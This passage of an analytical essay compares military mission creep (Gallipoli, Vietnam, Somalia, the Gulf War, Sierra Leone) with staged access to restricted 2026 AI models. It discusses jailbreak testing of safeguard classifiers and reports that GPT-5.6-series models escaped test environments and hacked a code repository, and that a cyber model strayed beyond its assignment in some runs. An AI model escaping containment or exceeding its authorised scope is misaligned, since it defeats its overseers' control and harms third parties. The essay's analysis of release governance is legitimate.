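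On 28 January the War Council gave the plan its final approval. Fisher, who had turned against it, said he had understood that the subject would not come up that day. Asquith answered that, after the steps already taken, they could not leave the question open. When Fisher rose to resign, Kitchener led him to the window, told him that he was the only one who disagreed and persuaded him to sit down again. The ships were on their way, and France had promised a squadron, but stopping would still have required no more than some awkward letters to allies. Fisher did little to help anyone who wanted to stop. Asquith and the Commission both understood his main objection to be that the attack would use up ships he wanted for his own Baltic scheme.

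### The prestige argument of 24 February

Troops became available sooner than Kitchener had expected, and on 16 February ministers decided to gather a large force near the strait. The bombardment was due to start in three days and the soldiers could not arrive for about a month, but nobody proposed waiting for them. The Commission called this a critical stage and thought the government should either have attacked quickly with both the army and the navy or kept to its plan of breaking off if the bombardment disappointed. Ministers did something in between. Kitchener withdrew the best division, the 29th, on the day the attack began and did not release it until 10 March.

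Aspinall-Oglander's figures show how the army's part grew. The figure for the April landings is from the London Review of Books.

| Date in 1915 | Allied troops assigned | Their task |
|---|---|---|
| 28 January | none | the fleet attacks alone |
| 6 February | two battalions of marines | land in small parties to destroy guns |
| 16 February | one regular division, and more from Egypt if required | wait near by and support the fleet if necessary |
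| 26 February | about 64,000 | operate around Constantinople once the fleet is through |
| 10 March | about 130,000, including 40,000 Russians | the same |
| 25 April | 75,000 | capture the peninsula so that the fleet can pass |

The Russians would not land until the British fleet had reached the Sea of Marmara, so they took no part in April.

The bombardment opened on 19 February with an inconclusive day's firing, and then bad weather stopped it for five days. During that pause, on 24 February, the War Council decided it could no longer turn back. The attack had drawn worldwide attention, and ministers thought British prestige now depended on finishing it. Kitchener said the army must help if the fleet needed it. Sir Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, was certain that a naval failure would be equivalent to a great defeat on land. Balfour wrote in a memorandum that day, reproduced in the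 Gallipoli Association's *24 February 1915*, that Britain must send as many troops as success required for an operation "to which we are now committed".

Only David Lloyd George, the chancellor, disagreed. He did not want the army "to pull the navy's chestnuts out of the fire". He accepted that the bombardment had committed Britain to fighting in the Near East, but said that if the ships failed, the army should try somewhere else.

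By then the fleet had been in action for a single day. It could still have sailed away, as ministers had imagined in January. All that had changed was how they expected a withdrawal to look. Their worry had some basis. When the outer forts fell soon afterwards, reports reached London that Italy might join the Allies, and the Greek prime minister offered three divisions. This interest from neutral countries suggested that a failure could put them off. But ministers never compared the loss of neutral support with the likely toll of a land campaign. They could hardly have done so, because they did not discuss how many soldiers it would take or what the soldiers would do.

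### Evidence from inside the strait

The fleet silenced the outer forts on 25 February, and small landing parties blew up many of the guns. These forts were easier to attack because the ships could stay out of range and choose where to fire from. Inside the strait, the mines, forts and mobile howitzers protected one another. The battleships could not get close enough to destroy the inner forts until minesweepers cleared the mines. The minesweepers were slow fishing trawlers with civilian crews, and they could not work under fire from the shore. Many of the shore guns were howitzers hidden behind hills, where naval shells could not reach them because they flew in a flat arc.

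Attempts to sweep the mines failed on the nights of 1 and 2 March. Carden still estimated on 2 March that he needed only fourteen more days of fine weather. General William Birdwood, whom Kitchener had sent to see the situation for himself, reported on 5 March that he did not believe the fleet could get through alone. By 9 March Carden had used three of the four weeks in the timetable he had given the government, and he was still on the second of his four stages.

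London responded by asking Carden to press harder. Kitchener chose General Sir Ian Hamilton to command the troops. In written instructions on 13 March, he still described a major landing as a last resort, but also told Hamilton that there could be "no idea of abandoning the scheme". The government had chosen a naval attack in January because it could abandon one, but within two months it had ruled that out in writing, before the fleet had made its main attempt.

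### The failed attack and the landings

Admiral John de Robeck, who had taken over when Carden fell ill, led that attempt on 18 March. The ships ran into an undetected line of 20 mines that a Turkish steamer had laid ten days earlier. Three ships sank and a fourth was beyond repair, according to Adams (2015) in *The Gallipoli Campaign*. The London Review of Books reports that a third of the force was sunk or too badly damaged to go on, and that no mines were swept.

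Ministers had reserved the option to withdraw if the naval attack failed. It failed, yet the War Council did not meet between 19 March and 14 May. Kitchener, with much urging from Churchill, decided on his own authority that Britain's standing in the East could not survive a withdrawal and that the army must go in. On 19 March Hamilton warned him that the army's part would no longer be subsidiary. Four days later Hamilton and de Robeck put off any further naval attack until the troops were ready. A naval experiment had become a land campaign without a meeting to approve the change. The Commission thought stopping the naval attack was inevitable, but called the failure to reconsider the whole plan a serious omission.

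At a meeting, someone might have questioned the number of troops. Kitchener had wanted 150,000 men in January, but Hamilton landed with 75,000. The London Review of Books says that nobody asked how half the force could be enough. Aspinall-Oglander does record a reason, though a weak one. When a senior officer mentioned the figure of 150,000 to Hamilton on 12 March, Kitchener interrupted to say that half would now do, because the Turks were busy elsewhere. The army's General Staff, whose job was to check such claims, had learned only the day before that anyone was planning a large operation there.

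The landings took 38 days to organise. Adams writes that in that time Turkey moved six divisions to the area and strengthened its defences. On 26 February, 30 men had walked around the tip of the peninsula destroying guns and returned without a casualty. When the 29th Division landed at the same place on 25 April, it lost 3,000 men before nightfall.

The Allies eventually committed nearly 500,000 troops, never got far from the beaches, and left in January 1916. Adams gives their casualties as 130,000, while Brucker says most sources put them at about 250,000. The larger total probably includes the many men who fell sick.

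Writers still disagree about what went wrong. Aspinall-Oglander thought the naval attack might have succeeded if the government had accepted heavy losses, and that half-measures ruined it. A historian writing in the London Review of Books thinks success was extremely unlikely however well Britain managed it. If so, more determination would only have caused more deaths. Both can agree that the government's worst choice was to continue without deciding how much it was willing to lose.

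The telegrams and dates are fairly reliable, but much of what people later said about their motives is less so. Kitchener drowned in 1916 before he could testify, the Foreign Office withheld documents, and the government censored the Commission's report and never published the evidence. Brucker complains that historians quote the report without mentioning any of this. Churchill and Fisher had also agreed between themselves on what they would tell the Commission.

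### Vietnam: guarding an airfield

In early 1965 the United States had about 23,000 military personnel in South Vietnam, officially to advise and support the South Vietnamese army against communist guerrillas. The United States was about to begin sustained bombing of North Vietnam, partly from an air base at Da Nang, and General William Westmoreland, the American commander, wanted Marines to protect the base. The ambassador, Maxwell Taylor, a retired general, was willing to accept one battalion. But he warned Washington on 22 February that once it gave up its policy of keeping ground combat troops out, it would find it very hard to avoid sending more.

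About 3,500 Marines began landing on 8 March, with orders to stay out of day-to-day fighting with the guerrillas. Less than a month later, on 1 April, President Lyndon Johnson approved two more Marine battalions and up to 20,000 support troops, and let the Marines take a more active part. A practical argument for this was that guards who stay behind a fence can do little about mortars two miles away. Johnson did not want the decision to look like a change, and the memorandum recording it asked officials to treat it as "gradual and wholly consistent with existing policy".

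Sixteen days after the first landing, John McNaughton, an assistant secretary of defense, had put percentages on American aims in a memorandum to his superior, Robert McNamara:

- 70 per cent: "To avoid a humiliating US defeat"
- 20 per cent: to keep South Vietnam, and then its neighbours, out of Chinese hands
- 10 per cent: to let the South Vietnamese enjoy a better and freer life

These were one official's private estimates and never became formal policy, but they help explain why the commitment was so hard to limit. The Marines could go home once the threat to the airfield had passed, but the aim of avoiding humiliation had no clear end point. Sending more soldiers also made a later defeat more humiliating. Since avoiding humiliation was 70 per cent of the purpose by that official's estimate, each reinforcement strengthened the argument for another.

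George Ball, the second-ranking official at the State Department, wrote to Johnson on 1 July that "once we suffer large casualties, we will have started a well-nigh irreversible process." He argued that the United States could not then stop short of its full objectives without national humiliation, and he thought humiliation more likely than success. He proposed capping the deployment at the 72,000 troops already planned and seeking a negotiated settlement. On 28 July Johnson announced an increase to 125,000 and said that more would follow.

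About 184,000 American troops were in South Vietnam at the end of 1965. The total rose to 385,000 at the end of 1966, 486,000 in 1967 and 536,000 in 1968. About 58,000 Americans and far more Vietnamese died in the war.

Johnson was aware of what he was getting into. He had read Ball's warning and heard him argue it in person. Leslie Gelb and Richard Betts argued in *The Irony of Vietnam* (1979) that American presidents generally knew the prospects were poor, and at each stage did about as much as they thought necessary to avoid losing. On that reading, better information would not have helped Johnson much, because he lacked a way of stopping that he was willing to accept.

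### Somalia: a larger task for fewer troops

By late 1992 civil war and famine had killed many people in Somalia, and militias were looting food aid. On 3 December the UN Security Council passed Resolution 794, which authorised a force under American command to use "all necessary means" to make relief work safe. The force peaked at about 37,000 troops, most of them American. It opened the roads in the south, and food got through.

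President George H. W. Bush planned a short operation in Somalia, after which the UN would take over. But the militias still had their weapons, and food convoys were safe only under guard. UN Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali wanted the Americans to disarm the militias before leaving. They were reluctant to take on general disarmament and left most of it to the UN force that followed.

Resolution 814, of 26 March 1993, gave it to a new UN force of up to 28,000. The force was to cover the whole country, disarm the militias, and help to rebuild the police, political institutions and economy. Madeleine Albright, the American ambassador to the UN, described the aim as "the restoration of an entire country". The UN had thus taken on a much bigger task with a smaller force, and anyone who measured the commitment by its troops would have thought it was shrinking. (The invented hospital that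 kept twenty users while its software took on more work made the same kind of change.)

On 5 June fighters loyal to Mohamed Farah Aidid, the most powerful faction leader in the capital, Mogadishu, killed 24 Pakistani peacekeepers. The next day resolution 837 authorised the UN force to arrest and detain those responsible. The UN's envoy soon offered a reward for Aidid, and in August the United States sent special forces to catch him. On 3 October the American forces raided a meeting of his lieutenants. Somali fighters shot down two helicopters, and the battle that followed killed 18 Americans and several hundred Somalis.

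Each of these steps had a sensible argument behind it. Guarding food did not remove the threat to it, and failing to respond to an attack on peacekeepers might have invited more attacks. The Security Council also voted openly on every new mandate, so it knew the mission was expanding. Each vote was in effect a checkpoint, but the votes changed the task without ensuring that the force could carry it out.

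Somalia also shows that setbacks do not always lead to further commitment. Within four days of the battle, President Bill Clinton sent reinforcements but promised to bring American troops home by 31 March 1994, which he did. Clinton had inherited the operation from Bush, and Staw's students likewise committed less to a failing choice when someone else had made it. The comparison is loose, though, because Clinton's own administration had backed resolution 814 and sent the special forces.

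### Operations that stopped, or grew and succeeded

People who write about mission creep choose cases like these because they went badly. This selection bias can make growth look more common and more harmful than it is. Few people write books about operations that achieved their purpose and ended. In January 1991, for instance, American forces flew 281 people out of the US embassy in Mogadishu and left, but discussions of the later American operation there rarely mention it.

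The Gulf War of 1991 is the best-known case of deliberately stopping at the original objective. Iraq had invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and UN resolution 678 authorised other countries to use force to get it out. After five weeks of bombing and 100 hours of fighting on land, Iraqi troops had left Kuwait and President Bush halted the offensive, though the road into Iraq was largely open. He and his national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, wrote in *A World Transformed* (1998) that removing Saddam Hussein would have broken their rule against "changing objectives in midstream".

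Yet the operation had grown considerably before it stopped. In August 1990 Bush sent troops to protect Saudi Arabia and called their mission "wholly defensive". In November he sent many more so that the force could attack. He had demanded from the beginning that Iraq withdraw from Kuwait, so the troops' task widened to match an aim he had already declared.

Stopping also had bad consequences. Iraqis in the south and north rose against Saddam, who crushed them while coalition troops nearby did not intervene. American and British aircraft then patrolled over Iraq for twelve years. People still argue about whether Bush stopped at the right point, but he did recognize that he had reached his stated aim.

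Britain's operation in Sierra Leone in 2000 went differently. In early May a rebel army, the Revolutionary United Front, took about 500 UN peacekeepers hostage and seemed likely to reach the capital, Freetown. Britain sent paratroopers under Brigadier David Richards to evacuate British and other foreign citizens. Within days they secured the airport and began the evacuation.

Richards then did much more than that. After seeing the situation himself, he assured the country's president that Britain would help stop the rebels, and began organising the government's forces, before London had clearly authorised either. Ministers later backed him. British troops drove off a rebel attack near the airport, and most left in June, but a training team stayed to rebuild the army. When a militia captured some British soldiers that summer, special forces and paratroopers rescued them, and one British soldier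 died in the operation. The civil war officially ended in January 2002, and most observers consider the intervention a success.

Britain's intervention in Sierra Leone does badly on the tests for planned expansion. Nobody had written down conditions for turning an evacuation into a defence of the capital, and the commander acted ahead of his instructions. The good result doesn't make that a good procedure, because a commander with worse judgement could have used the same freedom to start a disastrous campaign. Britain also didn't achieve the result alone. The UN force grew to about 17,500, Guinea's army attacked the rebels from across the border, and sanctions weakened the rebels' ally, Liberia.

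The better outcomes came when leaders could check the next aim on the ground and had enough forces for the immediate job, regardless of how much the operation grew. The Gulf War and Sierra Leone both involved more than their first announcements suggested, but leaders could tell whether Iraqi troops were still in Kuwait and whether the rebels held Freetown. They could not check aims such as "restore an entire country" or "avoid humiliation" in the same way. Bush also had more than half a million Americans in the region before he attacked, while Hamilton landed with half the number Kitchener had once thought necessary.

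In Sierra Leone, too, the mission expanded in line with what Richards found when he arrived, whereas the expansion at the Dardanelles went against what Carden and Birdwood were finding. Whether an expansion fits what commanders on the spot are finding is probably the most useful difference for anyone judging one, although it is easier to see afterwards. A handful of famous cases cannot show how often this difference holds. That would require a study of limited interventions in general, including the forgotten ones.

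### Where the comparison with AI releases breaks down

The most obvious difference is that an AI release usually has no enemy. Delay was ruinous at Gallipoli because the Turks used it to dig trenches, so the Commission reasonably concluded that Britain should have attacked quickly in strength or stopped. That would be terrible advice for a hospital testing a note-writing tool. Nobody fortifies the other clinics while the first one runs a six-month trial, and the hospital learns something every week. A half-measure can be disastrous in an invasion and exactly right in a pilot. (Criminals looking for ways round a model's safeguards are an exception, since they do use the time to improve.)

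Casualties also push governments to continue a military campaign, a pressure that few AI projects face. Ball expected deaths to make withdrawal unthinkable, because leaders would have to tell families that their relatives had died for nothing. A failed pilot has usually used up money and staff time. If an AI system kills someone, people are far more likely to see the death as a reason to stop the project than as a reason to continue it.

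Software is much easier to withdraw than soldiers on a beach, at least while the developer still hosts it. The soldiers need ships to leave, and the enemy shoots at them while they board.

The naval stage of the Dardanelles campaign shows why it is risky to rely too much on being able to withdraw. Until 18 March 1915, the British fleet could withdraw about as easily as a developer can switch off a hosted model. It had lost no battleships and held no ground, so it could simply steam away. Ministers had approved the attack for that reason, yet after one day of firing they persuaded themselves that they couldn't leave. Being able to switch off an AI system likewise doesn't ensure that the people responsible will be willing to do it.

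The fall of the outer forts was a real success, and it encouraged people in London to expect further success. But the fleet had succeeded from a safe distance, in open water, against old guns that could not reach the ships. A developer is in much the same position when its model has behaved well with fifty vetted companies, under close monitoring, and it is considering opening the model to everyone.

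## Restricted frontier models in 2026: Claude Mythos, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Nine weeks later, it released a similarly capable model to the public with new safeguards. OpenAI also restricted GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra that year, and soon widened access to both.

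### Access to Claude Mythos from April to November

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who had access afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and says it does not plan to make that model generally available | about 50 organisations |
| By May | Anthropic proposes adding about 70 organisations, and the White House objects | still about 50 |
| 2 June | Anthropic adds about 150 organisations | about 200 |
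| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5, and Mythos 5 for existing partners | everyone (Fable 5); the partners (Mythos 5) |
| 21 August | Anthropic builds Mythos 5 into Claude Security, its tool for scanning code | business customers of that tool as well |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 replace the earlier versions | everyone (Fable); vetted organisations (Mythos) |
| 6 October | Anthropic opens Mythos 5.1 to applications, in three tiers | any security team that qualifies, and some individual researchers |
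| 9 November | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 follow | the same division, with a cheaper Fable |
| 30 November | Mythos 5.2 reaches Amazon's cloud service for US government work | verified US public-sector security teams as well |

Anthropic set the first limits in its April announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026). Eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations would use Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic expected similar models to spread before long, possibly to people who would misuse them, so it wanted to give defenders a head start. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026) remarked that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build excitement, but he thought the caution was justified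 here.

Glasswing had clear limits on users and uses but no end date. Anthropic wrote that it intended the work to "grow in scope" and continue for many months. It promised to report publicly within 90 days and did so after 45.

### The White House objection

The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access from about 50 organisations to about 120. According to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*, the administration worried about misuse and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve 120 organisations without slowing the model down for the government. The article relied on press reports citing an anonymous official.

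The worry about misuse had some basis, because a small group in a private online forum had gained unauthorised access to Mythos on launch day. The worry about computing power had nothing to do with safety. The National Security Agency was using Mythos, so the government was objecting partly as a customer that did not want to share. Anthropic told Axios, for *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, that computing power was "not a constraint" and that it was still talking to the government about adding organisations. (The same government was in a separate dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models.)

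On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations, roughly twice the number the White House had opposed adding. Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that this followed weeks of close work with partners and the US government, but did not explain what had changed since the objection. It said that each new member had to meet security requirements, and estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. These were good criteria for choosing members, but they did not determine when to add them or how many to add.

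By then the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software (code that anyone may use and change), and they had patched 75, or 14 per cent. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Mythos is too dangerous for the public* mistakenly applied that percentage to all the flaws the partners had found. Its objection that too few had been patched still has force, because finding a flaw does not make it any safer until someone fixes it. Some volunteer maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

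### What Anthropic said it needed before a public release

Anthropic said in April that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, and it kept to that. But it also said it eventually wanted users to deploy "Mythos-class" models, meaning models of about that ability, safely and at scale. This depended on new safeguards, and Anthropic's description of what it needed changed over the following weeks.

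The table compares five statements. The first is the April announcement, followed by a progress report, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), and Anthropic's launch post for Claude Opus 4.8, which Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026) dates to 28 May. The last two are the June expansion post and Anthropic's launch announcement for Fable 5.

| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic said it needed | What it said about progress |
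|---|---|---|
| 7 April | to "make progress" on safeguards that block the most dangerous outputs | it would try new safeguards on a less risky model first |
| 22 May | "far stronger safeguards" | no company had strong enough ones, but it looked forward to a general release "in the near future" |
| 28 May | "stronger cyber safeguards" | progress was swift, and all customers could expect Mythos-class models "in the coming weeks" |
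| 2 June | "highly robust safeguards" | neither it nor, as far as it knew, anyone else had developed them |
| 9 June | safeguards "strong enough to reliably prevent misuse" | they were now robust enough for a general release |

Anthropic presented the 9 June wording as a reminder of what it had said in April, but the new wording was stricter. The April wording required only progress, which almost any working safeguard would have provided. None of the five statements set a threshold, such as how many hours of determined attack the safeguards had to survive, or named anyone outside the company who would decide.

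Anthropic's statements of 2 and 9 June are hard to reconcile. It may have meant "yet to finish" when it wrote "yet to develop", since it had been working on the safeguards for months and had probably begun the outside testing before 2 June. Or it may have decided during that week that its existing safeguards were good enough. The 9 June announcement did not mention the earlier statement.

### How Fable 5 hands over risky requests

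Fable 5 and Mythos 5 use the same underlying model but differ in their classifiers, separate AI systems that check for signs of misuse and can stop the main model from answering. Anthropic described the process for Fable 5 as follows:

1. The classifiers check whether a request concerns cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or looks like an attempt to copy the model by training another one on its answers.
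2. If they find nothing, Fable 5 answers.
3. If they find something, Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, answers instead, and the user sees a notice.

Anthropic deliberately made the classifiers too sensitive, and at first they sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, including harmless ones. Even so, more than 95 per cent of sessions involved no handover. This figure shows how rarely the safeguards interrupted users, but not how often they missed something dangerous, because a missed request doesn't cause a handover either.

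In one of several tests that Anthropic reported, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of cyberattack tasks. But nobody tried to bypass the classifiers in those runs, and Anthropic had set the system to block requests rather than pass them to a second model. The result therefore covers only the classifiers, not the combination of two models that customers received.

In other tests, people did try to get round the safeguards. A jailbreak is a trick for doing this, and a universal jailbreak works on many kinds of forbidden request. Anthropic offered rewards to outsiders who could find a universal jailbreak, and more than 1,000 hours of attempts produced none. An outside partner sent Fable 5 single harmful requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none of the requests. Other outside teams failed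 to find a universal jailbreak for longer tasks. However, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, made progress towards one in what Anthropic called a brief initial testing window.

The institute's partial success is the most worrying of these results, because a skilled team made progress quickly and had not finished. A thousand hours is also less than it sounds, since a thousand people can match that in an hour once a model is public.

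Anthropic accepted that it probably could not prevent every universal jailbreak, so it aimed to make them slow and costly enough that it could catch them before anyone used them at scale. It also began keeping business customers' data for 30 days, partly to spot attacks spread over many requests. The aim is sensible for a model that the developer hosts, but it is a lower standard than reliably preventing misuse, and it depends on how quickly Anthropic notices an attack, which none of the tests in the announcement measured.

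So Fable 5 met the condition as Anthropic worded it in April. It probably did not meet the stricter June wording, and in practice Anthropic replaced "prevent" with "make difficult and catch".

### Was the June release planned or rushed?

Those who see Fable 5 as a planned expansion can point to the first announcement, in which Anthropic said it aimed to use safeguards to make wide use possible and promised to try them on a less dangerous model first. According to Paath's *Claude Mythos Preview & Project Glasswing*, it did this with Claude Opus 4.7, its first model to block risky cyber requests automatically.

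The June release also loosened only some of the limits. Anthropic opened Fable 5 to everyone but blocked the use that had made Mythos frightening, and it kept the version without cyber safeguards for vetted partners. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Axios that there was no clear timeline for giving more vetted users that version (*Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*). Applications for it did not open until October. A company that only wanted to maximize sales would have been unlikely to make eager security professionals wait another four months.

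The case that Anthropic rushed starts with the week between 2 and 9 June. On 28 May the company had told all its customers to expect Mythos-class models within weeks, although on 22 May it had said that nobody had adequate safeguards. Breaking that promise would have been embarrassing. It then released Fable 5 while the AI Security Institute was partway to a universal jailbreak. On 2 June Anthropic had estimated that many rivals would need 6 to 12 months to build comparable models, so it had time to give the institute another month.

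Some of this is based on Anthropic's own statements. It said releasing Fable 5 safely "as soon as we could" was a priority, even if the safeguards were too broad, so speed was plainly one of its aims. It also wrote repeatedly about rivals catching up, but mainly to explain why defenders needed better tools quickly. Fable 5 does little for defenders because it passes most cybersecurity work to Opus 4.8, so fear of rivals was a much better reason for adding 150 organisations to Glasswing than for releasing Fable 5.

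The only evidence linking the release to a share sale is its timing. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, noted that the release came just over a week after Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. Share sales and models both take months to prepare, so the two could easily coincide by chance. The promise of 28 May also seems to have come a few days before the filing. But a company planning a share sale has a reason to look successful all spring, so the planned sale could still have influenced the release. Penn told Nolan that Anthropic was releasing Fable 5 because it felt more confident in its safeguards, but an executive would be expected to say this whether or not it was the whole reason.

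On balance, Anthropic planned the expansion but hurried the date. It paid for part of the hurry with classifiers that annoyed legitimate users, which is a much better way to pay than weaker classifiers would have been. The rest of the cost was unfinished testing, and that risk fell on the public. (Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 later in June and then restored them.)

### Mythos opens to applicants

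Anthropic kept widening access to the version with fewer safeguards. In August, it built Mythos 5 into Claude Security and said the model would later be added to partners' security products (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*). According to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*, the 5.1 versions came out on 1 September, again with Fable for everyone and Mythos only for vetted organisations.

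The larger change came on 6 October, when Anthropic merged Glasswing with a programme that had given vetted security professionals looser safeguards on its other models (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). Applicants now choose between three tiers. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) and ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) report a test in which Claude Opus 5.5 attempted each of ten multi-stage cyberattack exercises five times under each tier's safeguards.

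| Access | Who it is for | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Public | anyone | the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt |
| Defense | security teams, and individual researchers with a record of reporting flaws | blocked 46 at some point; 4 succeeded |
| Red Team | organisations that carry out authorised practice attacks | blocked none; 34 succeeded |
| Specialized | a small group allowed to test systems such as power grids and flight software | 67.6 per cent succeeded with no safeguards, which stands for this tier |

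Anthropic said these results gave it confidence that it could share advanced cyber skills safely. They show that the blocks for the public and for Defense Access work as intended when a model attempts this kind of exercise. But 34 successes out of 50 is 68 per cent, so on this test Red Team Access was no more restrictive than having no safeguards at all. Anthropic still blocks some actions at that tier, such as deploying ransomware, but the public's main protection there is Anthropic's choice of customers and its monitoring of what they do. The test measured neither, and Anthropic ran it on Opus 5.5 rather than Mythos 5.1.

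New applicants for Specialized Access go through a review that involves the US government. Existing Glasswing members moved into it without a new review for the models they already used. Skipping the review was convenient, and Anthropic presumably knew these organisations well by then, but it had admitted many of them to look for flaws in their own software and now moved them all into the tier with the fewest blocks. OpenAI's research partners for GPT-2 lost access automatically when their evaluation period ended, whereas Glasswing members kept theirs by default, which is usually how access grows beyond its original purpose.

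Glasswing's results can be used to argue for or against widening access. Partners reported at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found about 5,500 more by October. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports just over 9,300 patches so far, or about 7 per cent of the total. The data came from only 33 organisations, so both numbers are probably too low. On 8 October, two days after opening the new tiers, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

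Supporters of wider access can argue that more defenders are needed to fix all these flaws, while opponents can argue that attackers would now find well over 100,000 known weaknesses still open. Who is right depends on whether new members mostly fix flaws or mostly find more. Anthropic wrote in May that finding flaws no longer limited defenders, so the number of patches better measures whether the head start is working.

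Later changes have been smaller. Anthropic cut Fable's price from $10 to $8 per million input tokens (a token is a short piece of text), according to Goel's *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities*. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 blocks fewer harmless requests and that its safeguards are as robust as before. On 30 November, Anthropic opened Mythos 5.2 to verified American public-sector teams (*Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix*, 2026). This allowed approved customers to use Mythos for the first time on work covered by American export controls on military technology.

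### GPT-5.6: a limit that the government asked for

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 began with fewer users than Mythos and was restricted for a different reason. In June 2026, OpenAI limited it to about 20 partners at the US government's request, and each customer needed separate approval. OpenAI released it to the public in July.

Approving customers one at a time allows a close look at who they are and what they want to do, but it quickly becomes impractical. If each check took an official two working days, 20 customers would take 40 working days, but 2,000 would take about 16 years. A developer that wants a large market therefore has to replace individual approval with another method, such as published rules for applicants or safeguards in the model. That change should be a separate decision, because the new method may not stop the same people as the old one.

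When a developer restricts a model at a government's request, outsiders also have little basis for judging whether the restriction should have ended. The government may be satisfied, or the developer may have stopped deferring to it, and outsiders can't tell which. If the developer had instead promised to wait until its safeguards survived 2,000 hours of attack, anyone could ask how many hours they survived.

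Limits on customers could not have prevented the most serious trouble with GPT-5.6. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, which relays reporting by CyberScoop, models from the 5.6 series took part in several unauthorised hacks that summer. In one, they escaped from OpenAI's internal test environments and broke into part of a large online code repository. OpenAI was running these tests itself, so the limit that failed was the one on the models' autonomy. According to its later technical report, OpenAI did not trace the attack to its own agents until 20 July, which may have been too late to affect the public release.

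### GPT-6 Astra: a public model and a restricted one

OpenAI had more warning about GPT-6 Astra. In August, Reuters reported, the company said it could not rule out that the unreleased model would reach "Critical" in cybersecurity, the highest risk level in its safety framework. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra* (2026), and two days later it began releasing the model to selected organisations. It said paying ChatGPT users and outside programmers would get access within days.

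The public version of Astra refuses advanced cybersecurity requests. OpenAI kept the strongest cyber functions for vetted members of Daybreak, its trusted-access programme, which has a "Blue" tier for defenders and a "Red" tier for authorised attack testing. Anthropic had divided Fable 5 and Mythos 5 similarly, but Fable 5 passes risky requests to another model instead of refusing them.

The full headline of *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (Fadilpašić, 2026) adds that OpenAI released the model "anyway because it took 'years of research and big bets'". This is poor evidence of OpenAI's motive, because only the last six words are a quotation, and they could just as well describe how OpenAI built the model. If OpenAI had really argued that past investment justified the release, it would be a textbook case of sunk costs.

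Since then OpenAI has given some vetted customers more than it held back in September. On 5 November it introduced *GPT‑6 Cyber*, a version of Astra with extra training in finding, exploiting and fixing flaws. OpenAI says this version does better than Astra on most cybersecurity tasks, even when Astra does not refuse. It went first to selected Daybreak Red customers. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that all approved Daybreak Red customers were to get it "over the coming weeks". The reported schedule does not include any result from the first customers that would delay access for the others.

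OpenAI offered evidence that GPT-6 Cyber stays within its instructions better than the previous cyber model, GPT-5.6 Cyber. One test presented a tempting target outside the model's assignment. Without special safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber went out of bounds in 0.07 per cent of runs, compared with 5.51 per cent for GPT-5.6 Cyber. With those instructions, GPT-6 Cyber never did.

This is a large improvement if it holds up in real use. But OpenAI ran the test itself, and International Business Times notes that independent verification is limited. The model's training also included a simulation of that summer's break-in, so it may do better in tests that resemble the break-in than in unforeseen situations. The possible damage has also grown. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5 per cent on ExploitGym,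 a test of whether a model can exploit a given flaw, while its predecessor scored 32.1 per cent.

OpenAI is also under pressure to loosen the Blue tier. The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, reports that some security researchers feel at a disadvantage against attackers who use freely downloadable models with the safeguards removed. The complaint would justify wider access if those models already have the capabilities OpenAI is withholding. If they don't, loosening the limits would also help attackers, because some would pass the checks or steal an approved customer's login.

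### The four questions applied to the three releases

For Mythos, the table judges the release of Fable 5, since that was the largest widening.

| Question | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did anyone write down conditions beforehand? | Yes, but with no threshold | Unclear, since the limit rested on a government request | Partly: OpenAI rated the risk first, but the cyber version is spreading on a schedule |
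| Did the release meet them? | The April wording, yes; the June wording, doubtful | Outsiders cannot tell | For the cyber version there was no stated result to meet |
| Would someone starting fresh decide the same? | Probably, but after more outside testing | Perhaps, though news of the break-in would have been a reason to wait | Probably for the public version; for the cyber version, they would want independent tests |
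| Can the developer undo it? | Yes, as the June suspension showed | Yes, in technical terms | Yes, in technical terms |

Both companies announced each step, so none of the three cases was drift. They were not ratchets in the strict sense either, because both companies host their models and can cut off a customer, and OpenAI showed some willingness to hold back when it shelved the public release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra.

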